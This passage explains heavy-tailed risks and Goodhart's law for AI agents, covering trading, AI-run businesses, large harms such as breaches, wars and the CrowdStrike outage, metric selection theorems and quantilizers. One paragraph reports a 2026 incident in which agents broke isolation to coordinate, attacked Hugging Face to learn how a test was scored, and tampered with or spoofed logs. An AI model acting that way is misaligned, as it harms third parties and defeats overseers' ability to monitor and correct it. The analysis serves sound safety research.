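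| 4 years | 2.0 |

A trial of a few weeks can reveal an agent that loses money very quickly, but it can hardly distinguish a skilled trader from a lucky one. It provides even less information about rare losses, since a strategy with a 1 in 500 chance of ruin each day has a 97% chance of surviving 17 days.

### How an agent can escape the limits of one shop

Trading has its own limit on scale, because large orders move prices. In a 2011 study of about 500,000 trades on futures markets, Bence Tóth and co-authors found that a trade's effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size. Suppose an agent expects to gain a fraction e on each dollar it trades before this cost, and trading Q dollars costs k√Q per dollar. Its profit is

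e·Q − k·Q^(3/2).

The profit is highest when Q = (2e/3k)², and it is then 4e³/(27k²). Trading more than that reduces it.

The maximum profit therefore grows with the cube of the agent's advantage e. A trader with twice the advantage can earn eight times as much, because its most profitable trade is also four times as large. If advantages across strategies followed an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, profits would have a heavy, stretched-exponential tail. In a shop, by contrast, a better negotiator sells to mostly the same customers and earns only somewhat more.

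Borrowing increases the possible gains of either kind of agent, but it increases the chance of ruin faster. An agent that holds L dollars of an asset for each dollar of its own is ruined if the price falls by a fraction 1/L. With α = 3, the chance of such a fall is proportional to L³. If the chance of ruin on a given day is 1 in 8,000 at five times leverage, it is 1 in 1,000 at ten times and 1 in 125 at twenty times.

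A shopkeeping agent can also grow by copying its business. A thousand machines that each performed as well as GPT-6 Astra's would earn about $15 million a year in profit. If their results were independent, their total profit would vary even less, relative to its size, than one machine's profit. But copies of one agent share its weaknesses, so a trick that empties one machine could empty all of them.

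Copying leads to heavy tails when profits pay for further copies, because growth then compounds, as it does in ordinary firms. If chains of machines grow at 40% a year and half of them close each year, their sizes roughly follow a power law with α = ln 2/ln 1.4, or about 2.1. In a simulation, Fable 5 planned another way to grow beyond one machine, by turning a competitor into a wholesale customer whose supplies it controlled.

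*AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스* (유, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, its platform for businesses run by AI. An agent can use such a platform to copy existing businesses or to found new kinds of business, where a rare success might be worth far more than another vending machine.

Agents are not yet good at earning a profit, even in simulation. Chen and colleagues gave agents a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, and scored them on the cash they had after 500 simulated days. Each model had three runs. Many runs ended in bankruptcy, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than $1 million. No model matched a simple program that followed fixed rules.

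Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses on Pion, with $1,000 for each (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The ideas included same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
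| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses run by AI agents lost money, even before the cost of running the models. The losses ranged from $18 to $503, and the largest was 18% of the total. The results show no sign of a heavy tail, but 15 businesses over three days could hardly have shown one. Their growth had no time to compound, and if one new business in 1,000 becomes a great success, a sample of 15 has only a 1.5% chance of including one.

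Astra came first because it spent little and sold nothing. That was the best policy for this score, but it could be a poor one for an owner who can afford many failures. Suppose each new business has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $1 million and otherwise loses $200. Each business would then earn about $800 on average. But in a test with five businesses, an agent that founded them would have a 99.5% chance of losing $200 on each and ranking below an agent that did nothing.

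## Large harms that a metric leaves out

None of Andon Labs' 15 new businesses could lose more than its $1,000 budget. Harm to outsiders has no such cap, and it usually doesn't appear in the agent's accounts, so it becomes part of the error, which is the gap between the metric and the goal.

Each draw here is a harmful event, such as a data breach, an accident, a war or an epidemic, and the outcome is the number of records, dollars or lives lost. Such data measure how large a harm is once it occurs, but not how often an ordinary action causes harm, because nobody lists all the actions that did no damage.

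### Data breaches and cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of personal records exposed. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with a tail exponent α of 0.7 ± 0.1, low enough for the mean to be infinite. With such a tail, total losses typically grow faster than in proportion to time, even if breaches become no more frequent, so the total after ten years would be about 2.7 times the total after five.

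Much of this tail comes from differences between organisations. The size of the largest breaches grew with the number of employees to the power of about 1.3. Since organisation sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, this alone would give an α of about 1/1.3, or 0.77. The calculation also suggests that a thief who has broken into an organisation can take most of its records almost as easily as a few. An agent at a small firm therefore cannot cause the largest breaches in the data, but one mistake might expose nearly all of the firm's records.

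*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fit the sizes of hacking breaches since 2014 equally well. The limit is probably tens of billions of records, and breaches of more than 1 billion records have already occurred.

Financial losses are harder to study because companies are reluctant to disclose them. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with 132,126 cyber events, but only 3,792 included the loss and the company details they needed. If large losses are more likely to become public, the disclosed losses will make the tail look heavier than it is.

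Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite mean, which requires a tail exponent α above 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, while *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds about 1.2 for cyber complaints, 87% of which concern fraud. The estimates may differ partly because a typical fraud has fewer victims than a failure at a large company.

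*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) combines smaller events from insurance claims with 24 catastrophes from the past 30 years. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which gives an α of 0.70 to 0.85. The paper forecasts an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years. This forecast assumes that the power law extends to losses 100 times as large as any from 2020 to 2024, and that the number of victims is a good guide to cost.

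### Accidents and power failures

Insurance claims give a rough picture of industrial accidents. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* collects all but one of the table's estimates from other research. The remaining estimate, for power failures, comes from one of the 24 data sets that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested.

| Loss | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|
| Large commercial property losses, two Lloyd's syndicates | well below 1 |
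| Marine losses, a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Fire losses, a reinsurance broker in Belgium | about 1 |
| Banks' losses from failed processes, fraud and similar causes | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Default values for major damage in Swiss insurance rules | 1 to 2 |
| Customers cut off by US power failures, 1984–2002 | 1.3 |

All of these tails are very heavy, but the evidence for infinite means is mixed. Six of the eight lines of business in the banking row have an estimated α below 1, but only two are significantly below 1. The estimate for power failures has a standard error of about 0.3.

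Data on insured losses also combine small workshops with refineries and fishing boats with container ships. Part of the tail therefore reflects differences in the value of what was insured, which the manager of one workshop cannot change. Claims leave out much of the harm, such as injuries and pollution that the policy does not cover.

### Deaths in wars and epidemics

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with α = 0.53 ± 0.07 fits well. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

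Large wars may have become less likely since 1945, as some scholars argue, but the record is too short to reveal a moderate fall in the risk. Before 1940, a war with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average, compared with every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful. The recent pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

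Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and less reliable record. It has 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and includes civilian deaths. They estimated an α of about 0.67, which would imply an infinite mean, although no war can kill more people than are alive. To allow for this, they replaced each death toll y with

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

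where L is the smallest toll they counted and H is the world's population. For most wars, z is almost the same as y, but it grows without limit as y approaches H. They fitted a power-law tail to z and converted the result back into deaths. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling each to today's population, the mean was 37 million, about twice the average in the data. With a threshold of 50,000 it was almost three times the average.

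In the fitted model behind these corrected means, about 60% of expected deaths come from conflicts that kill more than 19% of the world's population, a larger share than any conflict in the data killed. If the tail falls off faster above 19% than the model assumes, the true mean could be close to the historical average. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, as with the Mongol invasions, which makes some old conflicts look larger.

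The estimate for epidemics is more disputed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. It estimated a mean of 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the data, and a 1/α of 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. This gives an α of 0.62, which suggests that the mean would be infinite if population size didn't limit deaths. But the estimate of 1/α is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value below which the mean is finite.

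Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that a lognormal distribution fits at least as well. Corral also shows how incomplete the record is, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485 (the Black Death) but about one every two years since 2000.

But the risk isn't small under a lognormal distribution. Corral's has a σ of 3.6. Its mean is about 14 million deaths, twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure, if no epidemic can kill more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020. The dispute is about the shape of the tail, and either shape allows epidemics far worse than the average on record.

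### Why short records look too safe

Suppose an action usually does $1 of harm, but one time in 1,000 it does $1 million. The average harm is about $1,001. A company that has taken the action 200 times has an 82% chance of having seen no disaster, and its recorded average would then be $1. With exactly one disaster, it would be about $5,001. The recorded averages of many companies would together come out about right, but most of the companies would underestimate the danger and the rest would greatly overestimate it.

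The same problem affects the sellers of crash insurance in the previous section and the debate about war. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts begin at random, there is a 52% chance that none will begin in a given 60-year period.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends customers new rules for detecting attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates crashed millions of computers.

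In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because every test and early rule accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, the company released a rule that required a specific value in that field. When the software tried to check it, it read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker was also designed for 21 values.

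According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of them. Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers, so staff had to fix each one by hand, which took some organisations days.

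Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against such failures, so it benefits if companies take the risk seriously. Its estimate still leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the public sector. The losses were very uneven, with six airlines together losing about $860 million and 130 manufacturers losing a combined $36 million.

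These figures leave out harm to patients. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitors and access to medical scans. The researchers measured whether the services responded over the internet, so they could not tell how many patients received worse care.

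An agent rewarded for releasing detection rules quickly would have had no reason to hold this one back. The rule had passed its checks, and four earlier releases of the same type had worked. Four successes are weak evidence of safety, since they would occur 66% of the time even if one release in ten caused a crash. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them used the field that failed.

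The agent's score might also have looked normal afterwards. By 29 July, the amount of the affected type of software online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and CrowdStrike normally sees this vary by about 1% from week to week. A report that compared only 29 July with a date before the update would have missed the outage.

### How small failures become large ones

When many companies use the same software, one mistake can make them all fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a failure this year. If their failures are independent, about ten companies will fail, and the chance of more than 30 failures is less than one in a million. If they all depend on the same program, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together, although the expected number of failures is still ten. The number of users varies enormously between programs, so the damage from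 faulty updates can be heavy-tailed even if every program is equally likely to fail.

Diseases and computer worms create extreme outcomes by multiplying, so a modest increase in how fast they spread can enormously increase the harm they do. If each case leads to 1.5 others, the 20th round of infection has about 3,300 cases, but if each leads to 2, it has more than a million.

The time it takes to stop the spread matters just as much. If an outbreak grows at a steady rate g and has a constant chance δ per day of being contained, its final size follows a power law with α = δ/g, as with the growing firms in the first section. With g at 10% a day and δ at 7%, α is 0.7, and about one outbreak in 126 reaches 1,000 times its original size. Doubling the chance of containment raises α to 1.4 and reduces that share to about one in 16,000.

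In a power grid, a line that fails shifts its load onto others, which may then fail too. If each failure triggers b others on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − b) failures, which is 2 when b is 0.5 and 100 when b is 0.99. When b is 1, the chance of more than n failures falls only as n^(−1/2), a power law with α = 0.5. An operator who saves money by running lines closer to their limits raises b, but may see little change in the number of routine faults before a very large cascade occurs.

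Wars become large mainly through escalation. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Simulations without such changes in intensity produced too few very large wars, and a war's duration explained little of its size. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, which limited their final size, but wars between states did not.

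### Limits on scope and reversible actions

A cap on damage is especially valuable when the tail is heavy. Suppose harms follow a power law with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $1. If no harm can exceed $1 million, the average harm is about $208. Lowering the cap to $1,000 reduces the average to about $24. With α = 2, the average is about $2 under either cap, because the largest harms contribute almost nothing to it.

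A company can set such a cap by limiting how many people, computers or dollars an action can reach. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, and waited to see the result, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. Most of Bing's product changes have this protection because they go through A/B tests, which expose only some users to a change and which Microsoft can end at any time.

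Being able to undo an action helps only if the harm can be undone too, or if someone undoes the action before the harm grows. Restoring the old version of a web page fixes a bad redesign almost at once. Deleting a leaked file from a server doesn't remove the copies other people have made, and reversing a decision to go to war doesn't bring back the people killed in it.

A limit also has to work without someone noticing the problem. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, installed new trading software in stages in July 2012, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, describes how old code on that server kept sending orders to buy and sell shares after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.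 The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop the trading. Nobody acted on the 97 emails mentioning the error that Knight's systems had sent to staff before the market opened.

AI agents can break through a limit themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, in environments that were meant to be separate, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to the summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI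 and Hugging Face incident*.

We cannot tell from one incident how heavy the tail of such harms is. But the separate environments were supposed to keep any one agent's mistake small, and once the agents could communicate, hundreds of them took part in the same mistake. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. With records this unreliable, even a metric designed to count this kind of harm might have missed some of it.

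## Choosing the action with the highest measured outcome

Companies improve their products by releasing the changes that test best, but choosing by a measure can also fail. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the best-known wording of his law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This doesn't always happen, and whether it does depends largely on how heavy the tails of the goal and the measurement error are.

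Each option has a metric M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the error. An optimizer keeps only options with M ≥ t, and a more selective optimizer uses a higher t. Taking the best of n options has much the same effect, because the highest M rises with n. The important quantity is the expected value of G among the options that pass.

### Two theorems about extreme selection

Kwa and colleagues prove two results about what happens as t grows without limit. Both assume that the goal and the error are independent, so knowing how good an option is reveals nothing about its error. Their Theorem 5 has three further conditions:

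- The goal has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Lognormal and power-law errors qualify.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. In symbols, t^p · P(G > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

As selection becomes more extreme, the expected value of the goal among the selected options then approaches its average over all options, so selection does no better than a random choice. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

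The third condition is needed because a rare success can still be worth a lot. Suppose the goal and the error both follow power laws with a minimum of 1 and tail exponents α of 3 and 2, respectively. When the metric exceeds a high threshold t, the chance that the goal is the reason shrinks like 1/t, but in those cases the goal's value is more than t. These effects cancel, so as t grows, the expected goal levels off at 3, twice its overall average of 1.5.

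Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors, such as normal errors, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows. With these errors, the expected goal grows without limit if the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit, whatever the shape of its tail.

For any level c, the proof compares options whose goal value is below c with options whose goal value is above c + 1. To reach the same cut-off, the first group needs an error at least 1 larger than the second. As the cut-off rises, the larger error becomes far less likely than the smaller one, so almost every option that passes has a goal value above c.

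Neither of the two theorems covers exponential errors. With a standard normal goal and exponential errors with a mean of 1, the expected goal levels off at 1.

An earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the contrast by comparing how quickly larger values become rarer. A standard normal quantity that exceeds 4 has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5, so a high total most likely combines a fairly large goal value with a fairly large error. A power-law quantity with α = 3 that exceeds 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5, so a high total most likely comes from a single huge error.

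Independent errors cannot make selection worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy their tail. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical companion to the post, outlines a short proof. For any fixed error x, M ≥ t means G ≥ t − x, and the average of the options above a cut-off is never below the average of all options. Choosing at random may still give a poor result, as at Bing, where the average product change did slight harm.

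### Which tail is heavier

The theorems describe limits, but the difference is already large at moderate scores. The table gives the expected goal value of an option with a given metric score in three cases. The heavy-tailed quantity is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has α = 3 and a variance of 3. In the first case, the error is normal, also with a variance of 3.

| Metric | Normal goal, normal error | Normal goal, heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed goal, standard normal error |
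|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 29.9 |

When the metric is 10, the expected goal is 0.4 if only the error is heavy-tailed and 9.6 if only the goal is. The metric has the same distribution in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the scores alone. To decide whether to pursue extreme values of a heavy-tailed metric, an agent therefore needs to know whether the tail comes from the goal or the error.

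When the metric is 3, the expected goal is slightly higher with heavy-tailed error than with normal error. Student-t errors are usually smaller than normal errors of the same variance, and most of their variance comes from rare extremes. A metric can therefore work well in everyday use and fail only when an optimizer searches widely.

Kwa and colleagues simulated this by drawing up to 65,536 options and keeping the one with the highest metric. The goal had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, except in one case where the errors had infinite variance. With normal errors, drawing more options always improved the goal value of the chosen one. With lognormal or Student-t errors, that value first rose and then fell as more options were drawn. In five of six such cases, the decline began between 100 and 1,000 options. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which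 has α = 0.5, selection never noticeably improved the goal value.

When the goal and the error both have heavy tails, an extreme metric value usually comes almost entirely from one of them. If they follow power laws with the same α and the same scale, each is equally likely to be the source. If the errors are twice as large at every percentile and α is 2, the goal is the source of a fifth of the extreme values. The expected goal then keeps growing as the metric rises, at roughly a fifth of the metric's rate.

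### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang rank options by the metric and examine the correlation between metric and goal among the top fraction q. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

Both forms can occur when the goal has an upper limit. Suppose the goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its expected value rises and then levels off if the errors are exponential, but rises to a peak and then falls back towards the average of 0.5 if they follow a power law.

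The fall occurs because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by a lot. With α = 3, errors above x average 1.5x. To pass a cut-off of 10, an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so the options with that goal that pass have an average metric of 15. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average metric of 14.5. Among the options that pass, worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

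*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form of the law, in which selection keeps raising the goal even as the goal's correlation with the metric tends to zero. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. The options that pass a high cut-off have nearly equal scores, so it is hard to tell from the metric which is best, but as a group they are still much better than the rest. The expected goal is therefore a better guide than the correlation to when to stop.

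### How selective can a metric with a correlation of 0.99 support?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the two are independent, the correlation between metric and goal is

ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

An optimizer should select no more narrowly than about the top ε of options. At a correlation of 0.99, ε is 0.14, so the selection should be no narrower than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

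The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal with power-law errors, and even there it is only a rough guide because it leaves out a constant factor. For example, if the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the errors have α = 3, and the correlation is 0.99, a random option from the top 14% has an expected goal value of 0.925. The expected value is highest, at 0.961, for the top 4%, and is still 0.936 for the top 1%. It falls below 0.925 only if the optimizer selects more narrowly than the top 0.7%.

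The rule can be wrong by many orders of magnitude under other assumptions. If the goal and the error are normally distributed and the correlation between goal and measure is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own formula gives a clearly positive correlation down to about the top 2 in 100 billion, and the expected goal never falls as selection becomes more extreme. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1 with more extreme selection, so there is no need to limit selection.

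An unbounded goal also delays the harm when the error has the heavier tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where α is 6 for the goal and 2.5 for the error and ε is 1/256, the strong form appears only at around the top 1 in 4 million. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, ε was 0.5 in the cases with finite variance, so the rule would have stopped at the top half. But the goal usually kept improving until selection reached the best of at least 100 candidates.

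The rule is still a useful warning that a metric with a high correlation in ordinary data may be unreliable for extreme options. Those options are too few to affect the correlation much, but a strong optimizer chooses from among them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a metric under the selection pressure it will face. An overall correlation can also hide groups for which the metric is misleading, and *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for A/B tests, looks for such groups among a site's users.

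### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the theorems. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that metrics usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. Such an error depends on the option being measured, unlike random noise added to every option in the same way.

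An error that depends on the goal can make selection much worse than chance, even if the metric is correct on average at every level of the goal. Suppose an agent chooses among 10,000 actions:

- Nearly all of them have a standard normal value, and the metric measures it exactly.
- One in 1,000 has a true value of −100. Its error is equally likely to be +200 or −200, so the metric shows +100 or −300.

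The average error is zero for both kinds of action, but about five of the harmful actions will have a metric of +100, while the highest metric among the others will be about 4. An agent that picks the action with the highest metric therefore has a 99.3% chance of choosing one worth −100. A random action is worth −0.1 on average.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* extends this idea to harms of unlimited size, so that the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity as the cut-off rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same can happen even if the error has the same finite variance at every level of the goal. In their example, the error has a slightly heavier tail for worse options, so selecting for extremely high measurements favours the worst options.

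Light-tailed errors are not always safe either. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal goal that the metric measures exactly outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores almost always come from options inside the range, so the expected goal levels off as the score rises. If the errors were independent of the goal, it would grow without limit, by Theorem 6. Their paper gives the limit in this example as 0, but it is 1, because options near the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a very high score.

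Dependence between the goal and the error can also reverse the usual effect of a heavier tail. In a model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and large power-law errors occur mostly when the goal is small. With a minimum error of 1 and a cut-off of 100, the expected goal is about 0.0001 if the error has α = 2, and about 0.000001 if α = 3. The expected goal is lower with the lighter tail because an extreme error is then stronger evidence that the goal is tiny.

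In a more concrete example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system that shows a user a series of items and adjusts them according to the user's answers. The answers drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The metric underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was still 0.8 over 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the highest metric had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

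Harms that a metric leaves out are a common source of dependence between the error and the goal. They lower the goal and raise the error by the same amount, so, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, the upper tail of the error can be the lower tail of the goal. But selection increases such harms only if they tend to accompany high scores. If product changes have hidden harms unrelated to their measured gains, the change with the highest measured gain among 1,000 has, on average, no more hidden harm than a random one. When a shopkeeping agent can raise its profit by lying to suppliers, however, the same act produces both the gain and the harm.

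Dependence between the error and the goal sometimes helps. Errors in estimates of the cost-effectiveness of aid programmes tend to be proportional to the true value, so the best programmes also have the largest absolute errors. Those errors can be heavy-tailed, but Theorem 5 does not apply because they grow with the goal. Even after lowering the estimates substantially to allow for error, a programme with a very high estimate is still probably much better than the median.

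### Measuring again

The simplest protection is to measure each option several times. Averaging works well for light-tailed errors, but its benefit for power-law errors depends on α. The average of n independent errors exceeds a large value x mainly when one of them exceeds n·x, which has a probability of about

n · P(X > n·x) = n^(1−α) · P(X > x).

Averaging ten measurements makes a large error 100 times as rare as it is with one measurement if the errors' tail index α is 3, but only about 1.6 times as rare if α is 1.2. If α is below 1, averaging makes large errors more common.

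The median is much safer than the average, because at least half of the measurements must be badly wrong in the same direction to distort it. For the Student-t errors in the earlier table, a single measurement is too high by more than 10 about once in 940 times, the average of three about once in 8,000, and the median of three about once in 300,000.

An optimizer can save effort by remeasuring only the options that scored best. The new measurement is an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, provided nobody uses it to choose again. In the example with a normal goal and heavy-tailed error, options that scored 10 would average 0.4 on a retest. A second score of 10 would be weak evidence that an option is excellent, because it would raise the expected goal only from 0.4 to about 0.85. With normal errors of the same variance, a second 10 would raise the expected goal from 2.5 to 4.

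A retest cannot remove an error that recurs, such as a metric's failure to count pollution. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics of the same goal, which helps to the extent that the metrics' errors have different causes.

If someone can measure the goal itself on a sample of options, the optimizer can also check where selection stops helping. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes an efficient way to do this. Rank N options from worst to best by the metric. The option with rank i is the best of a random group of n with probability

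C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each option's true value by this probability estimates the expected goal of the best of n, and one sample gives the answer for every n up to N. With 100 options, the top one has a weight of 10% when n is 10 and 50% when n is 50, so the estimates for large n depend on very few options. The method provides no information about searches through more than N options.

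### Limiting how selective the choice is

Another protection is to stop selecting before errors largely determine which option is chosen. The next table uses the same three cases, but the agent now picks at random from a top fraction of the options.

| Choice at random from | Normal goal, normal error | Normal goal, heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed goal, standard normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
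| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Top 7% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 2.9 |
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 | 6.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 | 15 |

When measurement error is heavy-tailed and the true outcome is normally distributed, an agent does best by choosing from around the top 7% of actions by measured outcome. Narrowing the choice to the top 0.1% loses about two thirds of the gain. If the true outcome is heavy-tailed and the error is not, stopping at 7% gives up about four fifths of what the agent could have achieved at 0.1%. A venture fund that applied such a limit to accurate forecasts would miss most of its potential returns.

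*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, so they need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems. The paper considers the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default, because the gap between what developers want and what a system does is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. The argument is most persuasive for an agent that can take actions unlike any in its test data. It is weaker for a fixed set of product changes, where a company can measure how well the winning changes perform afterwards and adjust its cut-off.

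*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect metric causes a catastrophe unless the metric contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But an agent whose capabilities are limited enough can use an imperfect metric to improve on the present situation. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

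### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea of limited selection to AI agents in a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those that human traders take. It ranks the actions by the metric and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take each one.

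Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to select any given action. If the metric leaves out only harms, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. For example, if ordinary actions cause an average of $1 of hidden harm, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes at most $100 on average, however closely the harm is linked to the metric.

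Choosing the best of n actions drawn from the base distribution has a similar guarantee, because no action becomes more than n times as likely. An agent that searches through every possible action has no such limit, since it may choose an action no person would ever take.

The guarantee is useful only if the average harm of ordinary actions is finite and reasonably small. In the earlier example of harms with α = 0.7, a cap of $1 million kept the average at $208, so the guarantee limits the average harm from picking among the top 1% of actions to $20,800. Without a cap, the average is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit. It therefore works best to limit both how far an action's effects can reach and how selectively the agent chooses. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If an agent separately picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10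 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey also shows that the guarantee can fail if the metric omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of people's usual actions do $100 of unmeasured good and the other half do $100 of unmeasured harm, for an average of zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the metric, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. When the unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating people has a guarantee.

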